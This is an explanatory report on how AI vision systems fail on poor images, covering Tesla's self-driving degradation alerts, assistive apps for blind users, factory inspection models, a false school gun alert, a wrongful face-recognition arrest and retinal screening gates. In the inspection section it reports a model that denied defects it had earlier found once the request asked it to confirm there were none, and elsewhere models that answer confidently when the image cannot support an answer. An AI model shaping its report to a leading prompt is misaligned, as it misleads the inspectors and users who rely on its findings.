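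It is less clear that Tesla's old radar would have saved Story. Conventional car radar measures distance and speed well but direction poorly, so it can have trouble telling a stopped car from a sign beside or above the road. The software often gives little weight to stationary objects to avoid braking for signs. Story and the 4Runner were probably both stationary or nearly so. NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. Many of those Teslas probably had radar, since the company had only just begun to remove it. A high-resolution radar would have had a better chance of saving Story.

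Tesla may have studied the question itself. It submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" in response to NHTSA's first request. The agency wrote in July 2026 that this document appeared relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. It asked for the related emails, test records and safety assessments. Lambert thinks the document "almost certainly" shows that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the document's contents, author and date are not public. If Lambert is right, the document would matter most as evidence of what Tesla knew and when. It would be weak evidence about today's cars unless the tests used similar cameras and software.

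### Where the case stood in December 2026

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. Since then, Tesla has apparently not issued a recall, NHTSA has apparently not closed the investigation, and no reply appears to have been published. TTNews noted in March that the upgrade to an engineering analysis could give NHTSA a basis for seeking a recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency usually completes this stage within 18 months, which would be by about September 2027.

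NHTSA has raised concerns about a possible defect but has not yet concluded that there is one. It has also not established that a timely alert would have prevented any particular crash. To establish that, investigators would need to know when the view became too poor in each crash, when the software detected this, when it alerted the driver and what the driver did next. NHTSA asked for most of these times in its July letter.

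### What the rules require

Krisher reported that the United States had no federal rules specifically for autonomous vehicles when the investigation opened. NHTSA can still seek a recall if it finds a safety defect, so a late alarm could lead to a recall even though no rule sets how early an alarm must come. However, this process starts after people have crashed.

The US rule on automatic emergency braking comes closer to a requirement set in advance. The 2024 version requires the braking system to detect its own malfunctions, including those caused by an obstructed sensor, and to notify the driver. Mud on a lens would presumably count, but sun glare is less clear because it neither breaks nor covers the sensor. Carmakers had until September 2029 to comply, but in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed a delay to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency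 Braking Mandate by Two Years*). According to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the proposal also clarifies the requirement to detect and warn of malfunctions. The rule covers emergency braking and would not set a standard for FSD's own alerts.

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. It applies in Europe and in other countries that have adopted it, but not in the United States. Broadly, the manufacturer has to declare the conditions the system is designed for, and the system has to aim to detect when it reaches those limits and inform the driver. An authority can examine both before the cars go on sale. But a system can only warn the driver that glare has taken it past its limits if it detects the glare, and NHTSA doubts that FSD can do this.

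## What happens when a blind user sends a blurred photograph?

The app usually answers, and the user can't check the answer by looking, the way a driver can watch the road or a radiologist can study the scan. A blind woman who photographs a box of tablets may not know that the label was out of the frame or that her thumb covered the dose. Apps sometimes ask for another picture. When they don't, she has to detect an error by touch, from memory or from the wording of the reply.

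### The VizWiz photographs

Much of the research uses VizWiz, a dataset that Gurari, Li and colleagues built from the records of a phone app released in 2011 (*VizWiz Grand Challenge*, 2018). Users took a picture, recorded a spoken question about it, and waited for an answer, usually from people online. The dataset has 31,173 of these questions, the most common being "What is this?"

Ten crowdworkers answered each question again for the VizWiz dataset. They could also reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, or "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.6% of the questions, at least half of the replies were one of these two. The share is similar in a later version of VizWiz, at 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions, according to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026). The two problems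 have different remedies. Crowdworkers labeled the picture sent with "What type of pills are these?" unsuitable, and a steadier hand or more light might fix that. They labeled a question about an expiry date unanswerable, and the user may need to turn the package over.

To protect privacy, the VizWiz researchers removed pictures that showed faces, addresses or prescriptions. The dataset therefore under-represents the labels that could do the most harm if misread.

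Chiu and colleagues, whose recognisability labels cover VizWiz photographs, also had five crowdworkers check each photograph for specific flaws. A flaw counted if at least two workers marked it. The figures for framing and blur in the last column of the table are calculated from other percentages in the paper.

| Flaw | Share of all photographs | Share of photographs with this flaw that were unrecognisable |
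|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | about 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Obstruction, such as a finger | 3.6% | just over 40% |

Overall, 14.8% of the photographs were unrecognisable. Darkness and glare were rare but often ruined the picture. Bad framing was the most common flaw, and it is not among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. The photographs are more than ten years old. Newer phones probably take fewer blurred and dark pictures, but a better camera doesn't help a blind user frame the picture.

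### How well do models read these photographs?

Garg and colleagues used household product photographs from VizWiz in their test. They counted an answer as right only if it gave the correct product, brand and variety. The table separates photographs with one flaw from those with several.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
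| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Every photograph in the test was clear enough for at least three of five crowdworkers to describe. When rotation was the only flaw, GPT-4.1 was right 89% of the time and Molmo 35%, although turning a picture sideways removes almost no information.

The wrong answers could be very specific. GPT-4.1 identified a blurred can of kidney beans, but Gemini described it as sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chili. Small changes in aim could also affect whether the models succeeded. All four failed on a blurred, sideways box of the cough medicine Mucinex with half of the first letter out of the frame. In a second photograph, still blurred and sideways but with the whole letter in view, three of the four got it right.

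This test cannot show whether the models would have expressed doubt, because the prompt told them to avoid vague language.

### Questions that the photograph cannot answer

Models rarely decline to answer a question that the photograph can't answer unless the prompt asks them to check whether it can. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested this on ordinary photographs. When asked the questions directly, eight open models abstained on an average of 11% of the unanswerable ones, and three proprietary models on 16%. When asked instead whether the picture could answer the question, the open models identified 78% of the unanswerable questions and the proprietary models 95%. However, the open models also wrongly rejected 23% of the answerable questions, and the proprietary models 32%.

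On VizWiz itself, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, tested nine open models on 512 questions, of which 166 were unanswerable. They studied contrastive decoding, a method meant to stop a model from guessing from its language prior. The software runs the model on the photograph and on a noisier copy, then favours words that become less likely when the noise is added. The method has a side effect when the prompt allows the model to reply "unknown". This permission usually raises the score of "unknown" more for the noisy copy than for the original, so subtracting the noisy result suppresses justified abstentions too. Their correction scores each possible next word as

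$$s=g+\alpha(c-r)$$

Here *g* is the word's log-probability given the original photograph and permission to abstain, *c* is its log-probability given the original without that permission, and *r* is its log-probability given the noisy copy without permission. The strength of the contrast is *α*. Suppose permission raises the log-probability of "unknown" relative to "200 mg" by 2 on the original and by 3 on the noisy copy. With *α* = 1, giving permission in both runs reduces the increase on the original to 2 + (2 − 3) = 1, while the corrected formula keeps the full increase of 2.

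Two versions of the correction beat the best competing method for each model by an average of 7.4 and 8.4 points on a score that credits both right answers and correct abstentions. However, most of the competing methods ran without the instruction allowing abstention, so the instruction alone may explain much of the gain. An app developer could add that instruction to a prompt at no cost.

### What the apps do with a poor picture

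Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, of whom 77% used Be My AI to identify products and 70% used Seeing AI. Be My AI sends users' photographs to OpenAI's models. It is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects users with sighted volunteers. Seeing AI is a free app that Microsoft's *Seeing AI* page describes as an "ongoing research project".

According to Be My Eyes' help page *Using Be My AI*, Be My AI asks for another picture if the first is out of focus, off-centre or too dark, and on iPhones it may suggest calling a volunteer. Users can also ask it whether a picture is out of focus. It turns on the phone's flash in low light. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or its barcode into view before they take the picture.

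Users have mixed opinions of this help. Of the 47 survey respondents who commented on Be My AI's feedback, 26 were positive. For Seeing AI's beeps, 14 were positive and 27 were negative or mixed. A common complaint was that the app reported a bad photograph without explaining how to fix it. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they would know why an app had rejected a picture. A request for another photograph is therefore much more useful if it tells the user what to change, such as moving the phone back.

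Be My Eyes tells users not to use Be My AI for medicines, dosages "or other safety issues". But in the survey, 39 of the 86 said they would usually or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label. The warning protects users only if they have another way to read the label.

The help page does not mention street crossings, though they are presumably among the "other safety issues". In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, one participant tried the researchers' app on a crossing light. Even a correct reading of a still photograph is risky at a crossing, because the light may change before the reply arrives. Be My AI delivers its reply only once the whole text is ready, so longer replies arrive later. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave long replies instead of the detail users needed.

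Newer apps describe the scene continuously. ScribeMe, which also works with Meta's camera glasses, has thousands of users in 140 countries, according to *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026). The Hungarian site Képernyőidő reports that ScribeMe's developer, Mark Morad, who is blind, warns that it can make mistakes and that nobody should use it as a stand-alone navigation or safety system.

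### How do blind users catch a wrong answer?

Blind users compare the app's answer with what they can feel, smell or remember, take another picture, try a second app, or ask a sighted person. They still miss many errors. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind people looked for mistakes made by an object-recognition app in their homes and found only about half, even after repeated attempts. Garg and colleagues suggest that many of the objects felt too similar to tell apart.

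Implausible errors are the easiest to catch. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) cites a report by the American Foundation for the Blind in which an AI tool read the label on a tube of topical medicine as "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user noticed the error immediately. It is much harder to notice when an app mistakes canned pears for canned peaches, as happened to a survey respondent whose husband is allergic to peaches. In the diary study, a participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app said there was none, and only a friend who happened to be nearby saw the mould.

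The diary study also suggests that many errors go unnoticed. The researchers compared the replies with the photographs and found false information in 22% of the replies to answerable questions. Participants gave low trust ratings to only 26 of 446 completed entries (6%). The two percentages are not directly comparable, because some entries had several questions and others had none, but the gap is large. The app's first descriptions may have encouraged too much trust, since about 92% of them contained no errors, while only 57% of the follow-up questions got a fully correct answer. One participant gradually stopped checking after seeing more and more correct replies.

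None of these studies documents a physical injury from a misread photograph. In the closest case, a survey respondent called the pharmacy after noticing that a prescription was taking far too long to finish, which suggests that the error had already affected the doses taken. The absence of recorded injuries is weak evidence of safety because people can report only the errors they discover, and participants in the diary study were told not to base critical decisions on the app alone.

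### Does the wording of doubt change trust?

The wording of a caption can affect whether a blind person doubts it. MacLeod and colleagues tested this in 2017, in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*. Blind people often trusted a caption that didn't fit the post it came with, and imagined missing details that would reconcile the two. They were more likely to conclude that the caption was wrong when its wording stressed the chance of error, such as "there's a small chance I could be wrong", than when it stressed the chance of being right.

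In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) conveyed doubt by showing where descriptions disagreed. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each describe nine difficult pictures three times, producing nine descriptions per picture. Fifteen blind and low-vision people then looked for unreliable claims. For each picture, they got one description, a list of all nine, or a combined version that pointed out agreements and disagreements. Each format had 45 trials.

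| Format | Claims flagged per picture | Flagged claims that were actually right | Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5 of 24 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 17 of 101 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 13 of 118 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged about five times as many claims with the combined version as with one description, without a higher share of false alarms. Part of the increase occurred simply because nine descriptions contain more errors than one, and the experiment doesn't show that participants found a larger share of the errors. All the pictures were difficult, so lower trust was probably justified, but we can't tell whether participants would also have trusted correct descriptions of clear pictures less. If all nine descriptions made the same error, participants would see no disagreement, which is also a weakness of semantic entropy.

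With a single description, uncertain language prompted only five of the 24 flags, and missing detail prompted 13. Two participants used length and detail to judge reliability. Both are poor signs of reliability in VLMs, which can invent details as easily as report them. Judging this way could make a short, accurate "I can't read the dose" seem less trustworthy than a long, wrong answer.

The experiment did not compare different wordings of the same doubt. A test for current apps would present both correct and incorrect readings with "probably", a percentage or no hedge, then measure how often users act on each kind of reading under each wording. A hedge that lowers trust equally in correct and incorrect readings would not help users tell them apart.

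### When is a cautious guess better than a refusal?

Refusing every flawed photograph would be too cautious for most uses. GPT-4.1 gave 846 right answers and 284 wrong ones on the flawed photographs in the product test. Refusing them all would withhold about three right answers for every error it prevented. That makes sense only if an error does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may be true for a medicine but probably isn't for a can of soup.

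A refusal also delays the user and sometimes leads them to give up privacy. Most survey respondents already needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted. Of the 86 respondents, 48 would usually or almost always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, while 46 leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. A medicine label involves both privacy and safety, so if an app refuses to read one, the user may have to choose between a stranger's help and no answer.

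Participants in the diary study asked for tentative answers. One wanted the app to say "I can't be too sure" and then give its best guess, and another would rather get rough estimates with caveats than have details left out. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that an app unsure whether a fruit is ripe should give its guess and tell the user to check the fruit's softness and smell.

A "probably" answer works for fruit because the user can check it another way. Tablets of 100 mg and 200 mg may feel identical, so "probably 200 mg" leaves her with a guess she can't test. A better reply would read out the name of the medicine if it is legible, say that the dose could be either 100 or 200 mg, and explain how to take a clearer picture. If the next photograph is no better, the app should tell her to ask a pharmacist.

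## How reliable are inspection and security cameras in poor conditions?

Some defect detectors that are almost perfect in good light drop to near chance when the light or the camera's distance changes. VLMs lose only a few points, but they miss many defects even in clear pictures. Researchers have hardly measured whether either kind of system reports uncertainty when an inspection image is poor. In two well-documented security cases, police acted on errors, a false alert in one and a false face match in the other, but the public evidence does not establish that a poor image caused either error.

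Unlike a blind user, who asks for each answer and can question it, people who rely on inspection and security software usually look only at the images it flags. The software scans thousands of images unprompted, and if it misses a cracked part because the picture was too dark, they may never find out.

### How software looks for defects

Factories photograph parts on the production line. A drone or a crawling robot can photograph bridges, pipes and power lines, and software picks out the images an engineer should examine. An anomaly detector scores each image by how unusual it looks, while a VLM answers questions in words, such as whether a part has a defect and where.

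Anomaly detectors usually learn from good parts alone, because defects are rare and varied. In MVTec AD, a standard collection of 15 kinds of object and texture, all 3,629 training images show normal parts, according to *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023). The baseline detector in *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) cuts an image into patches, converts each patch into a vector and finds the most similar patch from a good part. A common way to turn these comparisons into one score is

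$$s(x)=\max_i\,\min_{m\in M}\lVert v_i-m\rVert$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for patch *i* and *M* is the store of vectors from good parts. The software raises an alarm if even one patch is too far from everything in the store. For engine blades, the store held 133,376 vectors from 521 photographs.

An anomaly score that compares image patches with stored patches from good parts can change because of poor image quality as well as defects. Darkening the image of a good part makes its patches less similar to the stored ones and can cause a false alarm. Motion blur or heavy compression can smooth away a hairline crack, so the patch looks normal and the detector misses the defect. Dust can cause either error, since it may resemble contamination or cover a crack.

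A missed defect costs far more than a false alarm, and a missed crack in a bridge or an aircraft engine can kill people. If a second look by a person costs $1 and a missed defect costs $500, the second look is worthwhile whenever the chance of a defect exceeds one in 500, so the system can pay for itself even when most alarms are false. But people can check only so many alarms. If one part in 1,000 is defective and the detector wrongly flags 2% of good parts, 10,000 parts produce at most ten true alarms and about 200 false ones. If a failing lamp raises the false-alarm rate to 20%, staff have to check about 2,000 good parts or raise the alarm threshold and miss more defects.

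### What a change of light does to a detector

In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested detectors of missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly chose whether to darken each test image, zoom out or leave it unaltered. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a random good one. AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.34 for the detectors that compare images with normal ones. Among two of the strongest, CSAD fell from 0.977 to 0.681 and SALAD from 0.964 to 0.623.

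The losses were much smaller in *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), which used MVTec AD 2, a newer collection of photographs of the same objects under several lighting conditions. Across three changes of lighting, AUROC fell by at most 0.067 for one version of the detector and 0.025 for another. Underexposure hurt performance, while overexposure had little effect. The version that better detected defective images in changed light lost more of its ability to locate the defects, so a developer who tested only detection could pick the wrong version.

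Part of the gap between the two studies probably arises because *Reproducing INP-Former* compares good and defective parts under the same lighting, whereas Efe and Temizel mix the conditions. Suppose good parts score 10 in normal light and 30 in the dark, and defective parts score 20 and 40. AUROC is 1 within either condition, but it falls to 0.75 when half of the images are dark, because a good part in the dark outscores a defective one in normal light. A threshold of 15, set in normal light, would flag every good part in the dark. The mixed test is therefore closer to a factory where the light varies during the day but the threshold stays fixed. The studies also used different detectors, products and strengths of darkening, so mixing may not explain the whole gap.

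*ShiftSplit-AD* includes a test that alters only the good parts and leaves the defective ones clean. This isolates false alarms, but it is too harsh to estimate performance in use. In the example above, the test would give an AUROC of zero.

### VLMs on factory parts

*MMAD* (2024), an early benchmark for VLMs in inspection, has 39,672 questions about 8,366 industrial images. OpenAI's GPT-4o models did best, with an average accuracy of 74.9%, which *MMAD* describes as far short of what industry needs. *AnomalyR1* (2025) reports that training with GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on this benchmark by more than 14%.

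Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMAD*, tested the effect of image quality directly, which *MMAD* did not. They asked 11 VLMs the same questions about 410 images before and after degrading them, half with motion blur and half with low light. Six of the models are small enough, at 3 to 4 billion parameters, to run on a factory's own hardware. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions for five of the models.

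| Model | All questions | Defects, single image | Defects, with a good part for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.3% → 86.1% | 76.6% → 72.9% | 84.9% → 81.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.2% → 83.2% | 79.2% → 75.9% | 77.0% → 70.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 88.5% → 85.9% | 82.9% → 77.8% | 81.8% → 78.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.3% → 79.6% | 74.2% → 69.5% | 79.6% → 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8% → 93.0% | 86.1% → 85.6% | 86.8% → 86.3% |

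No model lost more than 3 points overall, but the total includes easy questions, such as what the object is. On questions about defects, several models lost 5 to 7 points. The kind of object mattered more than image quality. On clear single images, Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 80% of defect questions about ordinary objects and 61% of those about cables, transistors and circuit boards.

The wording of a request could also lead a model to fail to report a defect. One model reported frayed copper wires when asked neutrally about a picture of a cable, but when asked to "confirm that there are no major defects", it replied that there were none. An inspector in a hurry might well use the second wording.

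Arunan and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of written answers, but not the models' confidence. Their "unanswerable" questions are about objects or features that are not in the picture, so they do not test whether a model declines to answer because the picture is too dark. A written answer that only refuses gets a low mark, because the benchmark gives higher marks to replies that also say something useful about the part.

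*ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial images taken as objects fall past a camera, comes closest to measuring uncertainty. It tests whether software can recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data. Adding noise to the images generally weakened this ability in a small image classifier, although an inspector would need it most when images are poor. One method, which compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the training data, improved at the two strongest noise levels for inputs very unlike the training data. None of these experiments tested compression, although a drone that sends video over a radio link has to compress it.

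### The school alert that staff had already cancelled

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection system flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen on a school camera while he was with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found a bag of Doritos, according to The Baltimore Banner.

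Omnilert's software searches camera footage for objects that look like guns, and nothing public suggests that it is a VLM. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that company staff review alerts that meet a set threshold before the school receives them. In this case, the reviewers also thought they saw a gun and passed the image on.

The company has not released the image, and accounts of it differ. Its spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and how Allen was holding it. Allen, who saw the picture, described "two hands and one finger out", as quoted in BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student's Bag of Chips for Weapon*. The state's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not to the bag, The Baltimore Banner reported. Several officers at the scene thought the picture looked more like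 a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

Poor light may have contributed to the alert, since the sun had set about 40 minutes earlier. But a hand at a misleading angle can also cause a false detection in a sharp, bright image. Without seeing the image, outsiders cannot tell whether better lighting would have prevented the alert.

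The message's route is much clearer. The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*.

| Time | Who acted | What they concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert | Sent an alert about a possible gun |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police liaison | Saw no gun and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
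| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | Called the local police station |
| 7:23 | Patrol officers | Arrived in response to "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Human reviewers corrected the error within two minutes, but police still came because the alert and its cancellation were separate messages. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and zoomed in on the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on an image on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had searched the grounds.

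The alert also sounded more certain by the time it reached the patrol officers. Omnilert had sent a picture for review, but the officers received a report of a person with a weapon. Unless someone told them, they could not have known that a machine had made the first guess or that three people had rejected it.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. Their complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), alleges that the principal sent a screenshot of the alert to the school's officer, who forwarded it to police. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, it helps explain the failure, because a screenshot cannot show a later change in the alert's status.

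The complaint also alleges that the alert carried a confidence of 90%. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. Some of the others may have shown toy guns or other lookalikes, so the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing. If most alerts carried similar confidence, though, a responder who read 90% as the chance of a real threat would be badly misled, and forwarding the number with the picture could have made matters worse.

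Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, though the school system says it sends such notices to most staff only for awareness. Schools in Charles County, also in Maryland, use Omnilert too but send alerts only to the security team, according to The Baltimore Banner. Fewer people can then act on an outdated message. Raising the detection threshold would reduce false alarms but risk missing guns. Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that an Omnilert system failed to detect the gun in a shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025.

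### The arrest of Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a shoplifting he did not commit. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that face-recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's licence photograph to a 2018 video from the shop. The city later agreed to pay him $300,000.

Face-recognition software converts a face into a vector and ranks the photographs in a database by similarity. Some photograph always ranks first, even if the right person is not in the database, just as some token always has the highest probability when a VLM sees a black image. A minimum similarity score helps, but less so in a large database. If each comparison with a stranger has a chance *f* of passing the minimum, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* strangers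 is

$$P=1-(1-f)^N$$

If a system compares a picture with a million photographs, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 63%. If blur in the picture raised the chance per comparison to one in 100,000, at least one false match would be almost certain.

These figures are invented, and the role of image quality in Williams's case is not established. Detroit police now attach to each lead a general warning that error rates rise as image quality falls, but the settlement does not record how poor the still in his case was or whether a better one would have avoided the match.

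The lawsuit focused on what police did with the match. It alleged that a detective misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the arrest warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. (The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, helped represent Williams.) If so, the magistrate had no chance to weigh the doubt about the match. The city settled without admitting liability.

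### Rules that preserve the doubt

The settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) requires an examiner to describe the quality of the picture before a search and to reject an unsuitable one. The report on any lead must show the original picture and any enhanced version, and list whatever may make the result less reliable, such as low light, few pixels or a partly hidden face. The report must accompany any request for a warrant, so a magistrate can see the weakness of the evidence.

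The rules also bar police from arresting someone on a face match alone, or on a face match plus a line-up identification. The two are not independent evidence, because the software picks a suspect who resembles the person in the video, and a witness may pick the suspect out from five strangers because of the same resemblance. Police now need other reliable evidence before they hold the line-up, and they may not tell the witness that software produced the lead.

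Police may use face recognition only to investigate serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion. A shoplifting like the one in Williams's case would no longer qualify, regardless of image quality.

A warning alone seems to be weak protection. According to the ACLU of Maryland, in most known wrongful arrests based on face recognition, police had received a warning that the match was only a lead and arrested the person anyway. Like the Tesla crashes, these cases leave out the times when a warning worked. But they show that a warning can reach the right person and still fail, which is a different problem from the cancellation the principal overlooked or Tesla's silent yellow alert.

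Extra reviewers help only if they have different grounds for questioning a match. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that after Williams's arrest, Detroit police introduced a policy with three sign-offs. Under the settlement, two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. If all three compare the same blurred face with the same photograph, they may make the same mistake. Phone records or DNA can contradict the match because they don't depend on the image.

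The settlement also required an audit of Detroit cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face-recognition lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. The auditors had to record whether independent evidence supported each arrest or warrant. Their log could show how often police relied on a match alone, which can't be determined from the known wrongful arrests. Adding each picture's recorded quality would show whether poor images led to more of the unsupported arrests.

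## Does checking the image first work better than asking the model?

Checking the image first works better for some narrow tasks with a fixed question, such as looking for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A separate check can prompt the photographer to retake a poor image before the patient leaves. It helps less in an app that accepts any photograph and any question, because whether a question can be answered depends on more than image quality.

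Researchers have rarely compared the two approaches on the same poor images. In the closest comparison, Ahmed and colleagues found that a rule based on a separate image–text matching score prevented more answers about blank and mismatched pictures than a rule based on the model's own semantic entropy.

After an image-quality gate scores an image, the software can let the model answer, request another image, try to repair the original, or pass the case to a person.

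### How a gate scores an image

One simple measure of sharpness compares the brightness *I* of each pixel with that of its four neighbours:

$$L(x,y)=I(x+1,y)+I(x-1,y)+I(x,y+1)+I(x,y-1)-4\,I(x,y)$$

The score is the variance of *L* over the whole picture. At a sharp vertical edge between ink at 40 and paper at 200, *L* is +160 on the ink side and −160 on the paper side. If blur turns the edge into a slope of 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200, *L* is +40 and −40 at the two ends and zero in between. The edge then contributes a sixteenth as much to the score.

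This measure gives a blank wall a low score even in perfect focus. Independent noise with a standard deviation of σ adds 20σ² to the variance, so a dark, noisy photograph can score as sharp. Developers therefore combine several measures, such as adding a count of pixels at the minimum or maximum value, or they train a network on people's ratings, for example the recognisability labels for VizWiz photographs.

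*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the image check in IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease. The check has separate detectors for focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right area of the retina is in view. When it rejects a set of four photographs, it reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, so the operator has some idea what to change.

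As with a confidence threshold, the right cutoff depends on how bad a rejection is compared with a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as taking another picture, the gate should reject images on which the model errs more than 5% of the time. If a rejection makes the patient miss a day's work, and that is a quarter as bad as a wrong answer, the limit rises to 25%. A clinic that can retake the picture may therefore need a stricter gate than one that can only refer the patient elsewhere. To estimate the error rate at each quality score, the developer needs labelled images of varying quality from the camera in use. The statistical guarantees for confidence thresholds also apply to cutoffs on a quality score, under the same conditions.

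A quality check lets unreadable images through if its threshold is too low. RetCAD, another retinal-screening system, scores each image's quality from 0 to 100 and marks those below 25 as not analysable. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) had an ophthalmologist rate the images of 260 eyes. The images the ophthalmologist called uninterpretable had an average RetCAD score of 32, so RetCAD probably accepted many of them.

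### A sharp picture can lack the answer

A check that measures only sharpness and exposure would reject a badly blurred photograph even if it still showed whether a door was open. It would also accept a sharp photograph of a tablet box even if the dose was printed on a side not shown.

The same problem arises in medicine. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, a 2026 study of skin images, researchers covered the main lesion in 200 pictures, left the rest of each picture clear, and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model failed to abstain in 88% of cases and usually diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt made it describe the picture before deciding, it abstained in 72% of cases. That prompt is useful only if it does not also cause many refusals on pictures with a visible lesion. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions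 are erased from medical images* (2026) reports a similar failure on other medical images, and its main prompt allowed the models to zoom in or ask for clarification.

A developer can make the image check depend on the question. An app could require legible small print before it reads out a dose, but only visible large shapes before it describes a door. This works when the app handles a few known kinds of question. For arbitrary questions, deciding whether the image is good enough is almost as hard as answering, and the obvious way to decide is to use another VLM.

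### What happened in retinal screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Because a screening system checks every patient for the same damage, its developers can decide in advance what a photograph must show.

In 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. It gives a result without a clinician reading the images. In the trial, staff at ten primary care sites took the photographs after four hours of training. Experts completed a separate assessment of 852 patients, and the system gave a result for 819 of them (96.1%). Among those 819, it detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others.

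Reaching that 96% took repeated attempts for many patients. Only 65% got through the four photographs without a retry, and 20% needed three retries. Almost a quarter needed drops to widen their pupils, which the system recommends when the operator can't get good enough images without them. Much of the gate's benefit came from prompting the operator to take better pictures.

Poschkamp and colleagues tested the same system at a German diabetes centre without eye drops. It rejected the images of 438 of 1,716 patients (25.5%), and another 133 had no images or an incomplete set. All the patients also had an eye examination by an ophthalmologist. The counts in the table were calculated from the study's percentages.

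| IDx-DR result | Patients | Patients with more than mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease needing referral | 329 | 165 |
| No disease needing referral | 816 | 18 |
| No result | 571 | 130 |
| Total | 1,716 | 313 |

The system found 90% of the diseased patients for whom it gave a result, but only 53% of all diseased patients when those without a result are counted as missed. If everyone without a result sees an ophthalmologist, 295 of the 313 diseased patients (94%) reach one, but if none of them does, 148 diseased patients go unseen. The safety of the gate therefore depends mostly on what happens to patients whose images it rejects.

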